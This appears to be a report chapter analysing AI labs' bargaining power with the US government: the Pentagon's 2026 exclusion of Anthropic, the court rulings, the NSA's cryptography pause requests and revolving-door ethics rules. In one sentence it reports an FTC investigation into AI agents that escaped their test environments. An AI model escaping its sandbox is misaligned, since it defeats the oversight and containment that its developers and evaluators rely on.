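In June 2025 OpenAI said its annual revenue was $10 billion. Its Pentagon agreement would have added 1 percent a year to that if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years. The Pentagon committed $2 million, which is less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

Anthropic depends even less on the Pentagon. According to a Financial Times report that Poulson cites, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026, during its dispute with the government. That increase was 50 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

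The labs seem to want something other than immediate income. OpenAI used its award to launch "OpenAI for Government", an initiative to win and coordinate public-sector work. In August 2025 it agreed to sell ChatGPT Enterprise to every federal agency for $1 for a year, according to GSA (2025), which negotiates such deals for the whole government. In 2026 GSA announced a replacement that charges agencies for what they use, at a discount that will last more than two years. As with the Genesis credits, agencies that came to rely on the cheap service would then have to pay or switch, though rival labs were offering alternatives.

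A lab willing to sell to an entire agency for a dollar will not concede much to keep a $2 million agreement, so when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its terms, it needed a threat that could also affect the company's business with other customers.

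## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the balance of bargaining power

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from the defense industry unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the threat. A simple bargaining model helps explain why a buyer would make such a threat and why a seller might refuse anyway.

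### What each side has without a deal

Suppose a government and an AI company can gain a total of 8 units from a deal, which is the AI's value to the government minus the company's cost of supplying it. The price determines how they split this gain, and in a bilateral monopoly they have to bargain over the price.

Each side's fallback is what it would have if the talks failed. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining solution that, in its simplest form, gives each side its fallback plus half of the extra value a deal creates.

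| Situation | Government's fallback | Company's fallback | Gain that remains | Government gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative supplier | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Next-best supplier is worth 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Government can also impose a loss of 3 | 5 | −3 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The Pentagon was close to the first situation when it paid SpaceX's price for drone connections that nobody else sold. With a second supplier, the option to switch is enough to move 2.5 from the company to the government, even if the government never switches.

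A government that can also hurt the company, for instance by scaring away its other customers, gets an even better deal. The company accepts a deal that earns it nothing because refusing would cost it 3. If the government could impose a loss of 5, the company would end up at −1, worse off than if it had never dealt with the government. A company that foresees this has a reason not to sell to the government.

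The model also allows for refusal. Suppose the company would lose 7 in staff, reputation or principles by accepting the government's terms. A deal on those terms would then create a total gain of 1, less than the combined 2 the two sides have without a deal (5 for the government and −3 for the company). No price can make both sides better off with a deal, so the company refuses and takes the loss of 3.

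### The ultimatum

The fullest accounts of the dispute are in two court rulings, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

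In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil portal. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how reliable Claude is, but not about how much surveillance the law should allow.

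Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

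Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since a company can hardly be both essential and a danger. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because each would have left Anthropic worse off if it refused.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Later that day, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

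Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had just written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security when he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract the next morning. He wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The damage reached beyond the military. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had turned away from Claude, and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories had ordered Anthropic to stop work. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million, so the threat of losing that agreement alone would have been much weaker.

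### Could the government have taken Claude instead?

Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to fill defense orders ahead of other work, and the DX ratings that the China commission wanted for AI projects are issued under it. Under the ordinary rules for such orders, a supplier can generally turn down an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without the two limits was a product it did not sell. The government could have answered that the limits existed only in the contract and that the software would be the same.

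That second argument is fairly strong for the military's version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there and could not see the military's prompts. But if the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to train a model that refused less often, it would have been ordering new work from unwilling researchers.

Some advocates would go further and have the state own the labs. Ackerman bluntly calls for seizing the AI companies. A more careful argument is that no chief executive should be able to set conditions on how an elected government defends the country. But seizing a lab would face a legal obstacle. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over a lab, but it would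 have to pay the owners fair compensation.

Nationalization also has a practical weakness, because researchers at a seized lab could resign before training the next model. The D.C. Circuit's judges touched on this problem while ruling for the Pentagon, when they wrote that the military cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" because it needs each new version. Steelworkers could also resign from a seized mill, but a mill does not become outdated within a year, as an AI model can.

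Trump has since tried a milder form of control. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he issued a memo in June 2026 that requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or changing a model that troops depend on. The memo addresses the fear that a supplier could switch off its product during a war, while leaving the company with its owners.

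### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two laws send challenges to different courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

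On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do either.

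The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law applied because Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do, whatever the company's motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

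The judges also disagreed about the facts. Michael's memo had warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic could train new refusals into the next version, and that its restrictions had already stopped government users more than once. In the example discussed in Lin's ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

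The majority also cited a dispute over an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in an overseas military operation, which media reports identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Lin noted that the record did not show what the executive's concern had been.

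The two courts disagreed most directly about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it an award and tried to expand the relationship. Lin relied on Michael's statement in a memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found it telling that the government kept negotiating after announcing the punishment.

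The majority's timeline is persuasive about what triggered the break but less so about the size of the response. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth told every military supplier to stop doing business with it. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so both courts could be right about most of what they decided.

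Another weakness of the majority's theory is that it would make OpenAI, Google and xAI supply chain risks too, since they also train their models and could build refusals into the next version. Anthropic differed in that it had told the Pentagon about its limits and insisted on them. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

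On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

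### Seven months to leave Claude

The migration off Claude is an unusually good test of vendor lock-in because the Pentagon had not planned to stop using it. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all its systems within 180 days. On September 10, nine days after that deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that the Maven targeting software and Palantir's other work had switched "months ago".

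The Pentagon missed its own deadline by several weeks, but seven months is fast for the military. After 12 years, the F-35 program still has not fully worked out which technical data it needs. Rival labs already had Pentagon agreements and comparable models when the break with Anthropic came. Palantir, which the Pentagon would find much harder to leave, could also replace the model inside Maven.

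Anthropic also made the move easier, as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. Trump's order kept Claude running for six months. The United States began bombing Iran the day after the order, using Maven to choose targets, and Claude was probably still part of Maven. Trump had threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. He would not have needed to do so if the government had found a safe replacement.

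Officials have said little about the cost of the transition. Michael told reporters that it had "been great", and Vincent's account of his remarks gives no price. Engineers had to reconnect and retest systems, and staff had to learn how the new models behaved. Contractors paid part of the cost. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. The government may reimburse some of that expense where those companies work under cost-plus contracts.

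It is also unclear whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he had a strong incentive to say so. Another official, speaking anonymously, said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features on the unclassified portal, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

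### The dispute in the bargaining model

| Event | What it changed |
|---|---|
| xAI and OpenAI agree to supply classified networks | Raised the Pentagon's fallback |
| Defense Production Act threat | Would have taken away Anthropic's option to refuse |
| Designations and the ban on contractors | Pushed Anthropic's fallback below zero |
| Six-month phase-out | Protected the Pentagon while its alternatives were not ready |
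| Anthropic announces its Mythos model in April | Lowered the government's fallback in cybersecurity |
| California ruling | Reduced the loss the government could impose |
| D.C. Circuit ruling | Left part of that loss in place |

The Pentagon's fallback improved as the migration went on. Suppose another lab was worth 1 to the Pentagon in February, when Claude was built into its systems, and 5 by September. Without any threat, Anthropic would have received 3.5 in February and 1.5 in September. Lock-in was therefore worth 2 to Anthropic in February and almost nothing by September.

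A better product can reverse this. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to selected partners for defensive work. Ten days later, Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were already starting to use it, according to news reports that Lin cited. The government apparently wanted Mythos, six weeks after Trump had written "We don't need it, we don't want it".

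If the Pentagon had little use for Claude in the two forbidden areas, it would have given up almost nothing by signing a contract that kept the limits, and both sides would have gained. It most likely refused because it didn't want to set a precedent. Hegseth had ordered the same clause for every AI contract, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged the other labs to ask for their own. That makes the harsh response more rational, because it could also discourage those labs from asking.

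### The case that the government was not captured

The Pentagon prevailed over Anthropic, keeping its clause, replacing its most widely used frontier model within about seven months, and winning in the court whose ruling matters most for its purchases. Eight companies have since agreed to supply its classified networks. If any lab could have used the Pentagon's dependence on it to steer the Pentagon, Anthropic had the best chance, because it had the only frontier model in Maven on the eve of a war.

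The government's supporters add that the limits were themselves a form of private control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote a brief backing the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Under that arrangement, an officer might have to wait for the company's approval during an attack.

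That objection is serious even for people who like Anthropic's limits. Private limits may protect the public, but they are not democratic oversight, because voters did not choose them and the company can change them whenever it wants. Another lab might also set worse ones. SpaceX's restrictions on Starshield in Ukraine are an example of how one company's decisions can limit what an army can do.

### The case that punishment makes capture worse

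A buyer that punishes suppliers for refusing its demands ends up with more compliant suppliers. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling concerns only work for the Pentagon. Other labs that want government business may therefore avoid contract terms that the government could object to.

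A lab can accept every clause about how its model is used and still overcharge, oversell the model or shape the next set of requirements around its own product. Refusing a contract is weak evidence that a company intends to capture a program, because a company trying to gain influence over a buyer would usually accept.

Punishing a lab can also deprive the government of information. When Anthropic told officials that Claude could not safely run autonomous weapons, it was warning a customer about a defect. In a brief supporting Anthropic in California, 38 people who work at major AI companies said the measures against it would chill professional debate about the risks of these systems. A lab that has seen how Anthropic was treated might play down its next model's weaknesses, leaving the Pentagon to rely on marketing claims.

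The "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon won protects only as far as the law does. It leaves Congress to set the limits, as it should in a democracy, but Congress has not written specific rules on most military uses of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that some lawmakers want it to. Until it does, the executive branch largely interprets for itself what the clause allows.

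A better arrangement would let the Pentagon drop any supplier whose terms it dislikes but not let it penalize the supplier's other business. Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, and nobody in either case disputed that. In the bargaining model, the government would keep its fallback of 5 but lose the power to impose a loss of 3 on Anthropic, and Anthropic would get 1.5 instead of nothing. The government would still have most of the bargaining power. It would also get a clearer signal when a lab walks away, because the lab would be giving up a sale rather than risking its whole business.

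### When the NSA had to ask

The state was in a weaker position later in 2026, when it wanted AI companies to stop doing something. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Their discussions with the administration had begun in the summer and were kept from the public for months.

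On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the account and notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said that there was no immediate threat and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

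The labs may have paused without saying so. On December 6, Reuters reported that all three had stopped such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November (Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all of them had stopped.

Competition among labs lets the government replace one that refuses to sell it a model, but competition also makes research harder to stop, because a single unwilling lab can spoil the effort. Every lab therefore has something close to a veto over a pause. The government also learned of the danger because the companies chose to report it, and it could not have asked for a pause in research it did not know about.

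The labs had their own reasons to agree. Their customers also rely on encryption, and cooperation may prevent stricter rules. After Anthropic's experience in February, a request from a security agency also carries an implied threat. The labs therefore consented, but probably not entirely freely.

The government can do more than ask. Constantin reports that in June it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and some developers in India lost access overnight. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a practice he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He considers the NSA's handling of encryption smart and proactive. It may be, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials or the labs themselves are setting the limits.

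The NSA is now considering formal rules that, as Reuters described them, would require government security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses in encryption. The agency has already shared the proposals with AI companies. Such rules would give the state more control, but they could also protect the largest labs, since clearances take months and a university or startup may have no cleared staff.

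The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was relying on Anthropic to report its discoveries and hold back its research while the Pentagon was still excluding the company as a risk to national security.

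## People who move between agencies, AI labs and defense contractors

Some Pentagon officials who negotiate with AI labs come from the technology industry, and some of the labs' staff come from government. Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, was chief business officer at Uber years before he became the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at the White House, to run its national security policy.

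The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies that officials buy from or oversee. It matters for contractor capture because an official can favor a past or future employer without anyone paying a bribe. But it may also be the only way for the government to get staff who understand frontier AI. Lack of expertise can itself increase reliance on contractors, and the Army hired Boeing to run Future Combat Systems partly because it lacked staff who could do the job.

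### What the law lets one official do

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab owns $3 million of its shares. She becomes a full-time program manager at the Pentagon, runs a $50 million contract with the lab for two years, and then wants to go back.

The main criminal law on conflicts of interest, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, forbids a federal official to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that she knows would affect her own finances. The law also covers the finances of her spouse, her minor children, any outside organization that employs her, and any company with which she is discussing a job. So she cannot run a company's contract while she owns shares in it. If she sells the shares to comply, she can postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds.

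She could also ask for a waiver. The official who appointed her would have to determine in writing that her stake is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. The official can weigh the stake against her total wealth, so a billionaire has a better chance than an engineer whose savings are mostly in the lab's shares.

The law also lets officials own up to $15,000 of a publicly traded company's shares and still work on its contracts. It covers only "particular matters", such as a contract or a rule aimed at frontier labs, so the engineer could keep all her shares and help write a broad national strategy that calls for far more spending on AI.

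Even if an official sells her stock in her former employer, ethics regulations bar her from working on its contracts for a year unless her agency authorizes it.

An official who manages an AI lab's contract has to step aside from it when she starts talking to the lab about a job. Under the procurement integrity law, she must report any contact about a job with a company bidding for a contract she works on, and she may not reveal rivals' bids. If the contract she managed was worth more than $10 million, she may not accept pay from the lab for a year after she stops managing it. Congress applied this law to prototype other transactions (OTs) too, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by choosing that kind of agreement.

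The one-year ban has an exception for divisions of the company that make different products. A manager who ran a SpaceX launch contract could probably take a job in its xAI division immediately.

Once the engineer returns to the lab, another criminal law permanently bars her from contacting officials on its behalf about the contract she ran, though she may still advise her colleagues on what to say. Former senior officials may not lobby their old department about anything for a year after leaving. Under a 2017 law, the highest-ranking generals, admirals and equivalent civilians may not lobby the Pentagon, or help others to do so, for two years.

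### Part-time officials and outside advisers

The engineer could also advise the Pentagon without leaving the lab. As a special government employee, a status Elon Musk held in 2025, she could work for the government for up to 130 days in a year and keep her private job and salary. Section 208 would still apply, but if she sat on an advisory committee, the agency could waive it after deciding that its need for her expertise outweighed the conflict.

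The agency can instead appoint her as a representative, someone who speaks for an industry. Representatives are not government employees, so section 208 does not apply to them.

| Status | Can she stay on the lab's payroll? | Does section 208 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time official | No | Yes |
| Special government employee | Yes | Yes, with easier waivers on advisory committees |
| Representative on an advisory committee | Yes | No |

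Richard Perle's case shows how much a part-time adviser can do legally. In 2003 he chaired the Defense Policy Board, a panel that advises the defense secretary, while the telecommunications company Global Crossing was paying him to help win the government's approval of its sale. Of his $725,000 fee, $600,000 depended on the approval. He gave up the chairmanship after the press reported the arrangement, but the Pentagon's inspector general later found that he had broken no rule.

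### From industry into government

Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at the data company Scale AI. He has since returned to government as the president's science adviser.

Several senior Pentagon officials have ties to defense contractors or investment firms, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary who made Palantir's Maven software a permanent program, cofounded and ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from the weapons company Anduril. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary for critical technologies, is also a venture capital adviser. He has assured companies that if they work quickly, the department's "checkbook is open".

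David Sacks joined the White House in January 2025 as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was a special government employee and remained a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him written conflict-of-interest waivers. In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict.

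Sacks no longer holds that post, but he co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and still influences policy. In 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new models before release. The Bulletin reports that the order was softer than what the White House had previously floated, and that Sacks adjusted it before endorsing it.

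In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Weil has since moved to Meta. They advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. The law generally treats reserve officers on short duty as special government employees, so Sankar is barred from working on Palantir contracts. But he can advise on how the Army should adopt software, and he has publicly campaigned for rules that would speed up purchasing and help his company.

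In summer 2026 the Pentagon appointed 15 people to the Defense Policy Board, including Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm runs a fund for defense and industrial companies; Blake Masters, a defense technology investor; and Theo Wold of Palantir. These appointments give investors a regular way to advise the Pentagon on its priorities. Board members probably make fewer decisions about particular contracts than Feinberg does in his job.

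### From government into AI companies

Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. As a retired four-star general, he could not lobby the Pentagon for two years. This ban was still in force in June 2025, when OpenAI won its first big Pentagon award. The law allowed him to sit on the board and explain to his colleagues how military leaders think.

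OpenAI hired Sasha Baker, the Pentagon's former acting policy chief, to lead its national security policy. An Anthropic advisory council includes former intelligence and nuclear weapons officials. Christian Brose was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, and is now Anduril's chief strategy officer.

An AI lab that has never worked on a classified network needs someone who knows how clearances, security reviews and military budgets work. It may also value a new hire's contacts at a former agency or contractor, and the rules do not distinguish between hiring for expertise and hiring for contacts.

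### The president's son and Reflection AI

The startup Reflection AI is one of the eight companies the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May 2026. Its investors include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. He led the firm's investment, according to the Bulletin.

Section 208 does not apply to the president or the vice president, and it counts a minor child's financial interests as the official's own, but not an adult child's. The officials who chose Reflection could legally approve it if they had no stake in the company, even if they knew that the choice would please the president's family.

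### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, five days after leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

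Four officials lead the task force, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles:

- **Jay Clayton**, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Between those jobs, he chaired the board of Apollo, an investment firm that finances data centers.
- **Andrew Ferguson** chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
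- **Emil Michael** is the Pentagon official who buys from the labs and pushed to exclude Anthropic.
- **Scott Kupor** runs the government's personnel office. He was a managing partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

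Trump told the task force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and to represent the government in dealings with companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. It has no legal authority or budget of its own (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot award contracts, and the companies have little to gain from it except influence over policy.

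The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. Its leaders had already warned AI companies against reporting incidents late. The task force asked the president's science council for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the task force is focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton has received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

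The choice of the science council to write the report is a bigger concern than the backgrounds of the task force's leaders. Sacks co-chairs the council, and the members Trump appointed in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the Google cofounder Sergey Brin and Andreessen. The government is therefore asking people whose companies build AI, or sell the chips for it, how risky AI is and how to hold its makers accountable. They know a great deal about AI, but a panel without a stake in the industry could have questioned them and written the report.

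Michael's role poses a different problem, because he is building the system through which labs will report breaches and other incidents while his department buys their models. He could be tempted to play down a failure in a model that the military uses, or to exaggerate one at a lab he dislikes.

Contact with companies can also be adversarial, as Ferguson's case shows. His agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Companies dealing with the task force must consider that one of its leaders may soon demand their documents. That could make them more cooperative, but also less candid about their problems.

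### What the studies found

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) matched personnel records with tax data and found 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon working for 52 defense contractors. It estimated that at least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen or helped decide. In a 2021 report, the GAO found about 1,700 such officials at 14 of the largest contractors.

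These numbers show that the movement is common, but GAO did not test whether any official had favored an employer. A count cannot show favoritism because it includes no comparison with officials who never left.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018) studies US patent examiners, many of whom later work for the law firms that file patent applications. Supervisors assign applications within a technical unit largely without regard to which firm filed them, so examiners in the same unit see similar work. The examiners who left granted about 13 to 18 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring, and the examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have offered them jobs.

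When an examiner approved more of a firm's applications, other inventors cited the resulting patents less often than other patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality. If she had approved more because she knew the firm's field well, those patents should have been at least as good as others.

*The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) covers the corporate ties of every Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointee in six administrations and measures how much the connected companies' shares moved when the government announced the appointments. The shares rose by a little under 1 percent more than expected, or nearly $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. Close competitors did not gain, so investors were probably not just betting on a bigger defense budget.

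That study measures investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Investors could also have expected something harmless, such as an official buying a product because they know it is good.

### Favors, expertise or toughness

Economists have three main explanations for why companies hire former officials, and each implies something different about how officials behave before they leave.

If officials do favors for future employers, we would expect them to be lenient toward the companies that later hire them, as the patent examiners were. If companies are hiring for expertise, leniency should not affect who gets hired, and the officials may have done their jobs well. Officials might also be tough to show their skill, because a company in trouble wants to hire the lawyer who was hardest to beat.

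DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found some support for the last explanation in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*. Among the 336 SEC trial lawyers whose careers they followed, those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally enforced the law more aggressively, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

Some companies also pay for access. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by about 24 percent. The lobbyists still knew how Congress works, so the drop is a fair estimate of what their clients had been paying for the connection.

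A Pentagon official who chooses AI suppliers seems closer to a patent examiner than to an SEC lawyer, because the company benefits directly from the official's approval. An official who negotiates prices could impress a future employer by bargaining hard. But companies may prefer to hire officials who were easy to work with, and an overly generous contract for a new technology is harder to spot than a lost court case.

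The expertise explanation still matters for policy. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, argues that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules keep the government from competing with industry for AI talent. He wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. He is right that agencies need people who can tell whether a lab's claims are true.

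Part-time service is a risky way to recruit experts because they keep the outside jobs that create the conflict. Paying them more to work full-time would be safer, even if that meant compensating them for shares they had to give up. If selling early costs a researcher $2 million in future gains, covering that loss would look outrageous in a civil service budget, but it is 1 percent of the ceiling of a single $200 million agreement that the researcher might help negotiate.

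### Do the AI cases show influence?

The clearest proof of contractor influence on a Pentagon purchase comes from outside AI. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, discussed a job at Boeing with its finance chief while she was negotiating a multibillion-dollar deal to lease the company's tanker aircraft, and she then took the job. In 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy and went to prison for nine months. She admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing.

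Her case had everything needed to prove influence. She had a personal interest, took part in the decision, and decided differently than she otherwise would have, to the benefit of her future employer. Without a confession, investigators could look for the same things in early drafts, the scores officials gave competing bids, recusal records, and the dates of job talks and share sales. Researchers could compare how officials with and without ties to a company treated it.

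No AI case described here has evidence that complete. Sacks's role in the order on reviewing models comes closest, since he had AI investments and reportedly helped weaken the order. But he had long argued against heavy regulation of AI, and the change helped every frontier lab, so he might well have done the same without owning any shares. The earlier drafts and the advice he received from ethics lawyers would help show whether his investments influenced him.

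In Reflection's case, the public knows about the family's stake and the Pentagon's decision, but nothing about how officials made that decision. The most useful evidence would be a list of the other startups the Pentagon considered and its reasons for turning them down.

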